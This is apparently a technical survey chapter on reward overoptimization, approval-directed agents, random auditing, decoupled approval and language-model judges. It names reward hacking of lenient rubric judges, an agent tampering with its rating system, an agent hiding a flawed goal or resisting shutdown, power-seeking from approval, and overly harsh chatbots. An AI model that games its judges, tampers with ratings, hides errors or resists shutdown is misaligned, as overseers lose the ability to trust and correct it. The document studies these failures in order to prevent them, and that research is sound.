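In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. After one round, policies that had drifted more than about 200 nats from the original model had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies restarted from the original model each round kept positive scores even at large distances. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and every design still showed a little overoptimization.

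Restarting was important because overoptimized policies often failed to recover when each round continued from the previous round's policy. In one version of that setup, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but with rounds short enough to limit overoptimization in each. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for the policy to overoptimize before the next labels arrived.

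Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues had instead kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour would have enough weight. The gold model is fixed, so its old labels stay valid. People's standards can drift as the learner improves, so keeping every label may help less when people provide the labels.

### Ensembles

Fresh labels need people, or a model in their place. An ensemble gets more out of the labels that already exist. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

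- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five models each give an ordinary response 1.2, and give a strange one 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.0. The strange response wins on the mean, 1.64, because of one faulty model. Its worst-case score is 0.9, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1.64 − 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.94, where 1.40 is the variance of the five scores. The ordinary response scores 1.2 on both measures, so it wins under either.

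Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels in some experiments to simulate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no overoptimization, while the mean did when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

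Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single model with three output layers reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models.

Ensembles can only catch errors on which their members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. If those comparisons consistently favor longer answers, all five models will probably overrate a very long answer, and even the lowest score will be too high.

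### Penalties for drifting

Another common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point:

reward = r̂ − β_KL × log(π / π₀),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the response under the current and original policies. A response that has become 100 times likelier loses 0.05 points at β_KL = 0.01 and 0.92 points at β_KL = 0.2.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization with a single reward model, and this reduced performance considerably. With a worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not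 notably reduce performance. The combination makes sense because the ensemble changes which responses earn a high reward, while the penalty limits how far the policy can move toward exploiting errors that the ensemble's members share.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the limit on drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons would raise it by only about 0.7 nats.

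## Approval-directed agents

The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons in 2017 added up predicted rewards over a long horizon. Three years earlier, Paul Christiano had proposed an agent that never adds up predictions at all. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), he imagines a person called Hugh who oversees an agent called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

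a = argmaxₐ E[Hugh's considered rating of a].

Christiano contrasts an approval-directed agent with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever actions best bring about some outcome. The proposal is a thought experiment without results, and he warns readers not to take its details as precise.

Hugh rarely rates an action himself. Arthur might make billions of small decisions a second, and Hugh might oversee many such agents, so Arthur has to predict the ratings. Christiano considers several ways to do this. In the easy case, the program can query a system that answers questions in ordinary language. For each action, it asks what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In the hardest case, Arthur has only examples. Hugh occasionally rates an action, and Arthur fits a model to these ratings, much as TAMER fits Ĥ to key presses. Christiano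 thought this version promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

### Where the foresight comes from

Arthur, the agent, looks only at the rating of his next action, but that rating can reflect the distant future. Christiano tells Hugh, the human overseer, to rate action a above action b if Hugh expects a to have better consequences. This estimate, made before anyone has seen the outcome, is called non-myopic approval.

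The drawback is that Arthur can't use foresight that Hugh lacks. Suppose Arthur finds a chess move that wins by force in 20 moves, but Hugh would see only a lost bishop and rate it 0.3. Hugh would give a solid developing move 0.7, so Arthur plays that one. In Christiano's words, the quality of the decisions is limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

Much therefore depends on how good Hugh's judgement can become. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can spend far longer on it than on a real decision, and he can use assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge smaller steps, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, rather than whole moves. Many small choices that Hugh understands could add up to play much stronger than his own.

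Arthur can help too, by advising Hugh while Hugh is rating, suggesting a better overseer, or overseeing a more powerful successor himself. Christiano hoped to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both in parallel. This requires each overseer to recognize which changes are improvements.

*Abstract approval-direction*, a later post by Christiano, explains why the overseer may not have to be very wise. In its example, an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the agent's evidence gives box A a 70% chance of holding the diamond, an overseer with the same evidence would also favour A, and that is enough to make the agent choose as well as it can. The overseer only needs to know what the agent knows. Judging whole futures, as the designer of a goal-directed agent might have to, would take far more knowledge. But Christiano leaves open whether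 people with AI assistants can understand everything an AI system knows.

### How Hugh should choose the numbers

TAMER works if the model ranks the actions in each state correctly. Arthur is often unsure how Hugh would rate an action, so he has to average over possible ratings, and then the sizes of the ratings matter as well as their order.

In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh would identify the best action correctly whether or not the bridge would collapse, but a fatal collapse gets the same rating of 0 as a needless delay.

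One remedy is to make the penalty for caution small. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and 0.995 for staying put, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has a higher one. The other remedy is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew, so that driving gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends doing both.

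### Why errors might be milder

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If the human overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly too, and the overseer soon notices. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designers would otherwise change the goal. An approval-directed agent has no such reason unless the overseer would approve of hiding the error.

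The same reasoning applies to switching an agent off. An agent with a goal may resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal once off. An approval-directed agent may believe it could serve its user better by staying on, but it shuts down if it predicts that the user would rate shutting down higher. Christiano argues that even a crude model of people can predict that they would object to being killed or losing control. A predictor with many small errors might therefore still get the most important cases right.

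This argument is about typical errors, but an agent that takes the highest-rated action favors actions that the predictor overrates. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate actions by predicted approval is best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, the kind of selection that Gao and colleagues showed can lower true quality. The danger is smaller if Arthur chooses among a few ordinary actions, such as the four buttons in Bowling, than if he can write any computer program.

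Hugh's ratings contain errors as well, since he may approve of an action he misunderstands. Christiano's answer is to apply the approval rule to the agent's internal reasoning too. Arthur would carry out each step of his reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for Hugh's blind spots. The rule can't cover every step, because predicting Hugh's approval is itself a computation that would need its own prediction of approval, and so on without end. Christiano therefore lets the lowest-level steps follow fixed instructions or learned habits. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

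### Random auditing

A predictor of considered judgements needs some real judgements to learn from. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes how a system could collect them. Each time the system needs feedback, it randomly decides whether to consult a person, with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Whether or not it consults anyone, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked, so a person who is consulted may answer long after the decision. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times a day, and one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines.

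Random audits also keep the labels up to date, because they always come from the system's current behaviour. Labels gathered only at the start of training go out of date as the agent changes, which later happened with the Pong agents. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if the learner can't predict the coin, the audited cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that does well on the audited cases must also do well on the others. This guarantee applies to average performance and depends on having enough audits.

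In a closely related training problem, which Christiano called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in only some episodes but has to perform well in all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* grant page lists $50,000 for his work on the subject.

*Efficient feedback* suggests ways to get more out of each human judgement. One is to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and use it to train the main system while both keep learning. Comparisons might suit such an evaluator better than scores, the essay notes, because people may become stricter as the system improves and the scores would then need constant adjustment. Another is active learning, in which people label the cases likely to be most informative. This uses their time better, but the labelled cases are no longer a fair sample of the system's behaviour, so a designer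 who wants to keep the guarantee has to choose some audits at random.

### One audit in a thousand

If a purchasing system makes a million decisions and a person audits a random 1 in 1,000, that person rates about 1,000 decisions. At ten minutes each, this takes about 167 hours. Deep TAMER learned to play Bowling from about as many feedback signals, although a harder task might need far more.

If the system makes a certain mistake in 1% of its decisions, about 10 of the 10,000 mistakes turn up in the audits. The chance that the audits miss all of them is 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. On average, the first mistake audited is the thousandth the system makes. At $5 a mistake, the company loses about $5,000 before anyone notices, and it can then retrain the predictor.

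Suppose that one of the million decisions is to delete the only copy of the company's accounts. The chance that a person reviews it is 1 in 1,000, and even a review may not help, because the person's answer may come after the system has acted. The records then survive only if the predictor already predicts disapproval, and it may never have been trained on a rating of anything similar.

*Low stakes alignment* gives this difference a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value, k the delay in decisions before new data can affect the system, and T the number of decisions. Christiano's aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

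ρ × k × √T.

With ρ = $1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the limit on total loss is $100,000 for a million decisions, or 10 cents each. For 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or 1 cent each, so the limit on the average loss falls as the system keeps running. If one decision can lose $1 billion, the limit for a million decisions is $100 trillion, which is too high to be useful. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for certain simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar should hold.

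If people can't understand what a system is doing, it can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in thousands of tiny steps, none of which looks wrong to the people checking them. Audits wouldn't reveal this, because the auditors would make the same error in their ratings.

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes training an agent on imagined cases when its decisions must not go wrong even once. Before each real episode, a second program invents situations and tries to lead the agent into a disaster. If a judge finds the resulting record catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1. The real episode begins only after the second program has failed a set number of times. Christiano doubted that this could work alone, since the second program may miss the situation that matters. The judge also has to recognize disasters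 that may look harmless, which for a powerful agent would take a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent. *Handling adversarial errors* adds that a learned system's errors are hard to predict, so they may come at the worst possible time.

### How Arthur differs from a TAMER agent

TAMER and Arthur both take the action with the highest predicted approval, but they predict very different kinds of approval.

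| | TAMER | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | A trainer's quick reaction | A judgement after long thought |
| Time to form the judgement | Seconds at most | A few hours in Christiano's example |
| Which action it refers to | The algorithm guesses from the delay | The question names the action |
| What the person knows | What they see of the task | Ideally, everything the agent knows |
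| Where the ratings come from | A person watching live | Occasional ratings, such as random audits |

An approval-directed agent gets each rating for a named action, so it avoids the credit-assignment problem that made Deep TAMER spread one key press over 76 actions. But a 15-minute session with Deep TAMER gives about 720 signals, whereas 720 judgements of three hours each would take 2,160 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The agent therefore has to infer much more from each rating, or learn about people from other sources, such as what they write.

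Thinking at length should also reduce the drift in trainers' standards, because Hugh can answer the same question carefully every time. Some drift will remain because how good an action is depends partly on what Arthur does next. Hugh might rate a risky opening move 0.2 while Arthur is a beginner and 0.8 once Arthur can follow it up.

### What a predictor might learn instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to Christiano's claim that a rough model of people would be good enough. A predictor might learn the rule that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, under its own definition of utility. That rule could fit ordinary decisions well, but in an unusual case it could give the highest rating to an action that kills the users.

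Christiano was unconvinced. Such a prediction would be wrong about the users, obviously and even comically so to a person. He replied that the important question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that noticing this may look easy to us only because we are humans predicting humans.

More ratings don't necessarily settle this. Two predictors might agree on all of 10,000 audited purchases and disagree only about an action that the system has never been able to take. Another 10,000 audits of purchases couldn't distinguish them. Yudkowsky worried about such cases, where success on a familiar test is weak evidence about the situation where failure would be fatal. Language models have since made Christiano's side of the argument more plausible, because they learn a great deal about human disapproval from text. But knowing what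 people usually disapprove of doesn't make a predictor reliable on actions chosen because it rates them highly.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has no major benefit to justify its cost. Part of the argument is mathematical. Take any approval function M(s, a), and let s′ be the state that follows action a. Define a reward as

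R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

If the reward R for an action is its approval M minus the discounted best approval available in the next state, an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of R will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes M. For example, if M is 8, the best approval available in the next state is 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then R is 8 − 9 = −1. Adding back the discounted value of the next state, 9, gives 8 again. Good approval feedback and good reward feedback can therefore produce the same policy. With either kind of feedback, the agent may have to reason about the distant future to do well, even if it is trained on immediate scores.

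Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted this but thought it missed the main advantage, which is that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they give approval than when they specify a reward. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan look best to an agent that optimizes over a long horizon, while a small error in approval is less likely to do so. His example was a boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Converting approval into a reward would also be wasteful, because the agent would have to work out again which actions deserve credit after the overseer had already done so.

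Ngo's second argument was about capability. If an agent sends an email, an overseer who gives rewards can wait for the reply before rewarding or punishing the agent, and the learning algorithm then assigns credit to the email. An overseer who gives approval has to decide right away whether the email was good. This may be very hard for new strategies, because nobody knows yet how good the actions are.

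Shah suggested letting the overseer watch the whole episode and then rate each action separately. Ngo answered that this would bring back the original danger. If ten actions together trick the overseer into thinking that the eleventh state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce the whole plan. Ngo called this arrangement semi-myopia. His answer is also relevant to the 2014 proposal, which lets Hugh use the benefit of hindsight.

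Ngo and Shah disagreed most about how people judge actions. Ngo argued that if an overseer approved of whatever seemed likely to yield more berries, the agent would learn to gather power and resources, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, imagined approving of actions that seem likely to lead to a fun adventure. He argued that many nearly separate approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo denied that the approvals were separate, because Turner would judge every action by whether it leads to a fun adventure.

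Both sides came to agree that their main disagreement was over whether an overseer can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thought it could, provided it is more capable than the agent. He was thinking of schemes where AI systems help a slow but powerful overseer train a faster agent, which could then surpass any person but not its overseer. Ngo had also assumed a more capable overseer and remained unconvinced. The argument is hard to settle in the abstract, and *MONA* later tested a version of the idea experimentally.

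### Decoupled approval

An agent can also corrupt the ratings. In the version of Christiano's proposal that learns from examples, the agent, Arthur, predicts the rating that someone will eventually enter. Suppose his overseer, Hugh, would give 1 for ordinary work and 0 for hacking the rating system, but a hacked system would record the reverse. If Arthur thinks he will hack it with probability p, the expected rating is p for hacking and 1 − p for working. He hacks if p is above one half, so his prediction about his own behaviour can be self-fulfilling.

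In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. The rating changes only the rated action's probability.

Say an agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. True approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but once the agent tampers, the overseer's rating for that step reads 10 whatever the question was. If the agent asks about the action it carried out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the average ratings are:

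- **Working:** (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5
- **Tampering:** (0 + 10) / 2 = 5

Working stays ahead because the false 10s affect both questions equally. Its lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.5 and would be only 0.01 for an agent that tampers 99% of the time, so learning slows down but still goes in the right direction.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the incentives stay correct for a broad class of corruptions, and their agents learned in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible. The result fails if tampering favours particular answers. For example, if tampering changes the overseer's ratings to 10 for tampering and 0 for working, the average ratings become 5 for tampering and 0.5 for working.

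Decoupling needs approval given in advance, because the agent never carries out the action that the overseer rates. It therefore can't be used with an ordinary reward, or with the reaction of a Bowling trainer who waits to see how many pins fall. *Abstract approval-direction* warns that an agent may come to choose actions whose description alone distorts the judgement of the person reading it. Decoupling doesn't protect the overseer from this, because it can happen whether or not the agent carries out the action.

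## Language-model judges in place of human raters

In the easy case of Christiano's 2014 proposal, a system could answer questions in ordinary language about how Hugh would rate an action. Language models can now answer such questions. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. It needs no feedback from the person it replaces, it can give reasons for its scores, and designers can change its standards by rewriting its instructions.

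When TAMER's Ĥ is wrong about its trainer, the trainer's next key press corrects it. A language-model judge gets no such correction, and its answers come from its general training and its prompt, regardless of what a particular trainer would have said. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge replaces P_human, the probability that a person prefers one response to another, with the model's probability, P_AI. The results then depend on how well P_AI matches P_human and on how the differences affect training.

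### Constitutional AI: a judge labels the comparisons

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used a judge to make a chatbot less harmful. Their method, Constitutional AI, replaces human labels about harm with 16 written principles. One of these asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give. The method has four steps:

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. It then criticizes each answer by a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers train a new chatbot on the rewritten answers.
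2. The new chatbot writes two responses to each prompt.
3. The judge, a separate language model, reads the conversation, both responses and a random principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better. Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
4. As in RLHF, a reward model fitted to these labels supplies the reward for further training.

The judge labelled 182,831 pairs. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, so the judge replaced only the human labels about harm.

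Using probabilities as labels affects how far apart the reward model scores two responses. If the label is p, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the scores differ by log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it usually settled on one option, so its labels were close to 0 or 1 and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better.

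Chatbots trained for too long became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 principles instead of one. They judged most of these remedies by reading samples, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Crowdworkers chose between responses from different chatbots, making 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. At any given level of helpfulness, the chatbots trained on the judge's labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels.

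This comparison favours the judge, though, because the human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had led crowdworkers to reward evasive refusals. In the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer responses that explain their objections, so the chatbot trained on human labels was tested against a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. The result shows a practical advantage of judges, since rewriting a page of principles is much easier than collecting 100,000 new labels, but it doesn't show that the judge recognized harm better than people did.

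### RLAIF: human and AI labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), at Google, ran a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained two policies in the same way, except that one reward model learned from human comparisons and the other from comparisons made by a language-model judge, PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' outputs against those of the model both had started from.

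| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first and third rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two policies' summaries directly, each policy won half the time.

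Correcting for length affects the results more than the choice of labels does. Both policies wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, against 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the evaluators' choices from relative length, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. The correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over 50%.

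The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73–77% of the pairs in that dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are easier. Smaller judges did worse, at 73.8% and 62.7%. They estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

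### Scoring outputs directly during training

In both methods so far, the judge's opinions pass through a reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In this version, called direct RLAIF, the judge reads each new response and rates it from 1 to 10. The judge assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the score is the weighted average

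s = Σᵢ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10.

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Rescaling this to run from −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36. With averaging, two responses can get different scores even if the judge would give both a 7 when limited to a single number.

When the smallest PaLM 2 model scored summaries directly, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same judge labelled comparisons for a reward model instead, the figure was 68%. After correction for length, the figures were 65% and 59%. Lee and colleagues suspect that direct scoring did better because no information is lost in fitting a reward model and the judge doesn't go out of date.

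For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A judge can therefore improve a policy as capable as itself, much as Deep TAMER's trainers produced agents that bowled better than the trainers did. But the judge has to read every response during training, so using a large judge takes a lot of compute.

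### Rubrics: grading against written criteria

A rating from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric spells it out as a checklist for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on questions in medicine and science, where many answers have no simple key to check them against:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good response.
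2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These count for 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The policy writes 16 responses to the question.
4. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each response against the criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
5. The learning algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards likelier.

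One of their examples is a question about how much of a drug a patient should receive. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 2 + 2.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the essential one about the recommended dose still scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81.

In a variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. This did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues evaluated it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

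| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model writing them could see a reference answer. Expert knowledge still helped, but it came in before training instead of through ratings of the policy's outputs. Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter slightly less. Policies trained with different judges scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without them.

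However, GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the policies and evaluated them, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well for the wrong reason. Better results on multiple-choice science questions, which have definite answers, suggest that at least some of the improvement was real.

Rubric training can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. Rubric rewards can also be combined with rewards from programs that check answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the combination beat either kind of reward alone.

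### Feedback for an agent in a maze

Judges can also replace the trainer of an agent that moves through an environment. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, using three grid mazes and three simulated robots. They described pairs of consecutive states in words and asked a language model whether each change was good. A neural network then learned a score σ(s) for each state from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

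In the hardest maze, the agent had to find keys and unlock two doors to reach its goal. GPT-4 ranked 99% of the state pairs from this maze correctly and Llama-3 70B ranked 90% correctly, but Mixtral (60%) and Llama-3 8B (58%) did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

To tolerate wrong answers, Lin and colleagues reward the agent with the change in score instead of the score itself:

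r = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁).

If the language model compares the same pair of states several times and a fraction c of its answers favour the later state, training pulls the later state's score minus the earlier state's score towards log(c / (1 − c)), as with the labels in Constitutional AI. When nine answers in ten favour the later state, the reward for reaching it is about 2.2. When the answers split evenly, the reward is zero, so the agent gets no signal where the model is unsure.

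Rewarding differences between scores also weakens the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found. If an agent walks in a loop through states with scores of 1, 3 and 2, rewarding the scores themselves gives a total of 6 per lap, while rewarding the differences (+2, −1 and −1) gives zero. Lin and colleagues still needed a small penalty per step, or discounting, to prevent reward hacking, but the exact size of the penalty mattered less than with direct scores.

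With one answer per pair, agents trained on answers from Llama-3 70B or GPT-4 learned well, while those trained on answers from the two weaker models failed in both mazes with locked doors. Lin and colleagues then simulated a model that is right only 60% of the time. Ten answers per pair raised the agent's return from zero to nearly the best possible. If the errors are independent, the majority of ten such answers is wrong 17% of the time, and the answers tie another 20% of the time, which produces no reward. Asking Mixtral five times per pair also helped in every task where they tried it.

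Repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time. For a one-legged robot learning to hop forward, Lin and colleagues asked the models to compare speeds, and the weaker models' judgments favored going faster over simply moving forward. Using the scores directly as rewards worked better on this task. The method also needs state pairs from all over the environment before training begins, and these are easy to collect in a simulator but not in the real world.

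### Bias that training amplifies

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a formula. The judge's score for a response is

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the response's real quality, ε is random noise, and B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favouring long, flattering or self-praising answers. Noise averages out, but a policy can raise its score by producing responses with a larger B.

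One such bias comes from the order in which a judge sees two responses. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, the next smaller model in 21% and the smallest in 56%. The large model usually favoured the first response and the smaller ones the second. These figures are from 2023 and may not hold for current models.

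To correct for a judge's preference for one position, designers can average the probabilities it gives a response in both orders. If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.7. A judge that always gives the first position 0.7 produces a label of 0.5. This works because the designers know what to reverse, but they have no equally simple way to cancel a preference for answers that merely sound complete.

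### Judges that give too much credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges apply a rubric correctly. The standard was the majority vote of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The table compares four judges with the majority vote.

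| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

The weakest judge's mistakes nearly all favour the response. Leniency of this kind makes reward hacking easier.

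Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A judge that was correct on 83% of criteria for ordinary medical responses was therefore wrong about most of the new credits it gave late in training. Agreement measured before training is a poor predictor of a judge's accuracy on responses that a policy has optimized to score well with that judge.

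In most wrong credits, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, read in a claim that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many, and its share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 28%.

Using a stronger judge is thus effective but expensive. A cheaper option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability of those responses with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the better the policy has absorbed what the rubric asks for. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this measure stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training judge's own score kept rising, so it did not indicate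 when to stop.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade it on other medical questions. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's scores fell 22 points from their peak. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would shift one curve but not make the two move in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with reward models.

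Yang and colleagues reasoned that a model can easily learn to exploit a fixed rubric, so they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

Late in training, the stronger judge's average score for the largest policy was higher with half the criteria dropped than without dropout: 30.1% versus 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% versus 50.4% in science. The scores still fell during training, but less steeply. The science policy without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Dropout is mainly useful when a stronger judge is too expensive to use to find the peak.

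Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a whole.

### Long answers and missing penalties

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

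Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including specific content, and under 9% to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead.

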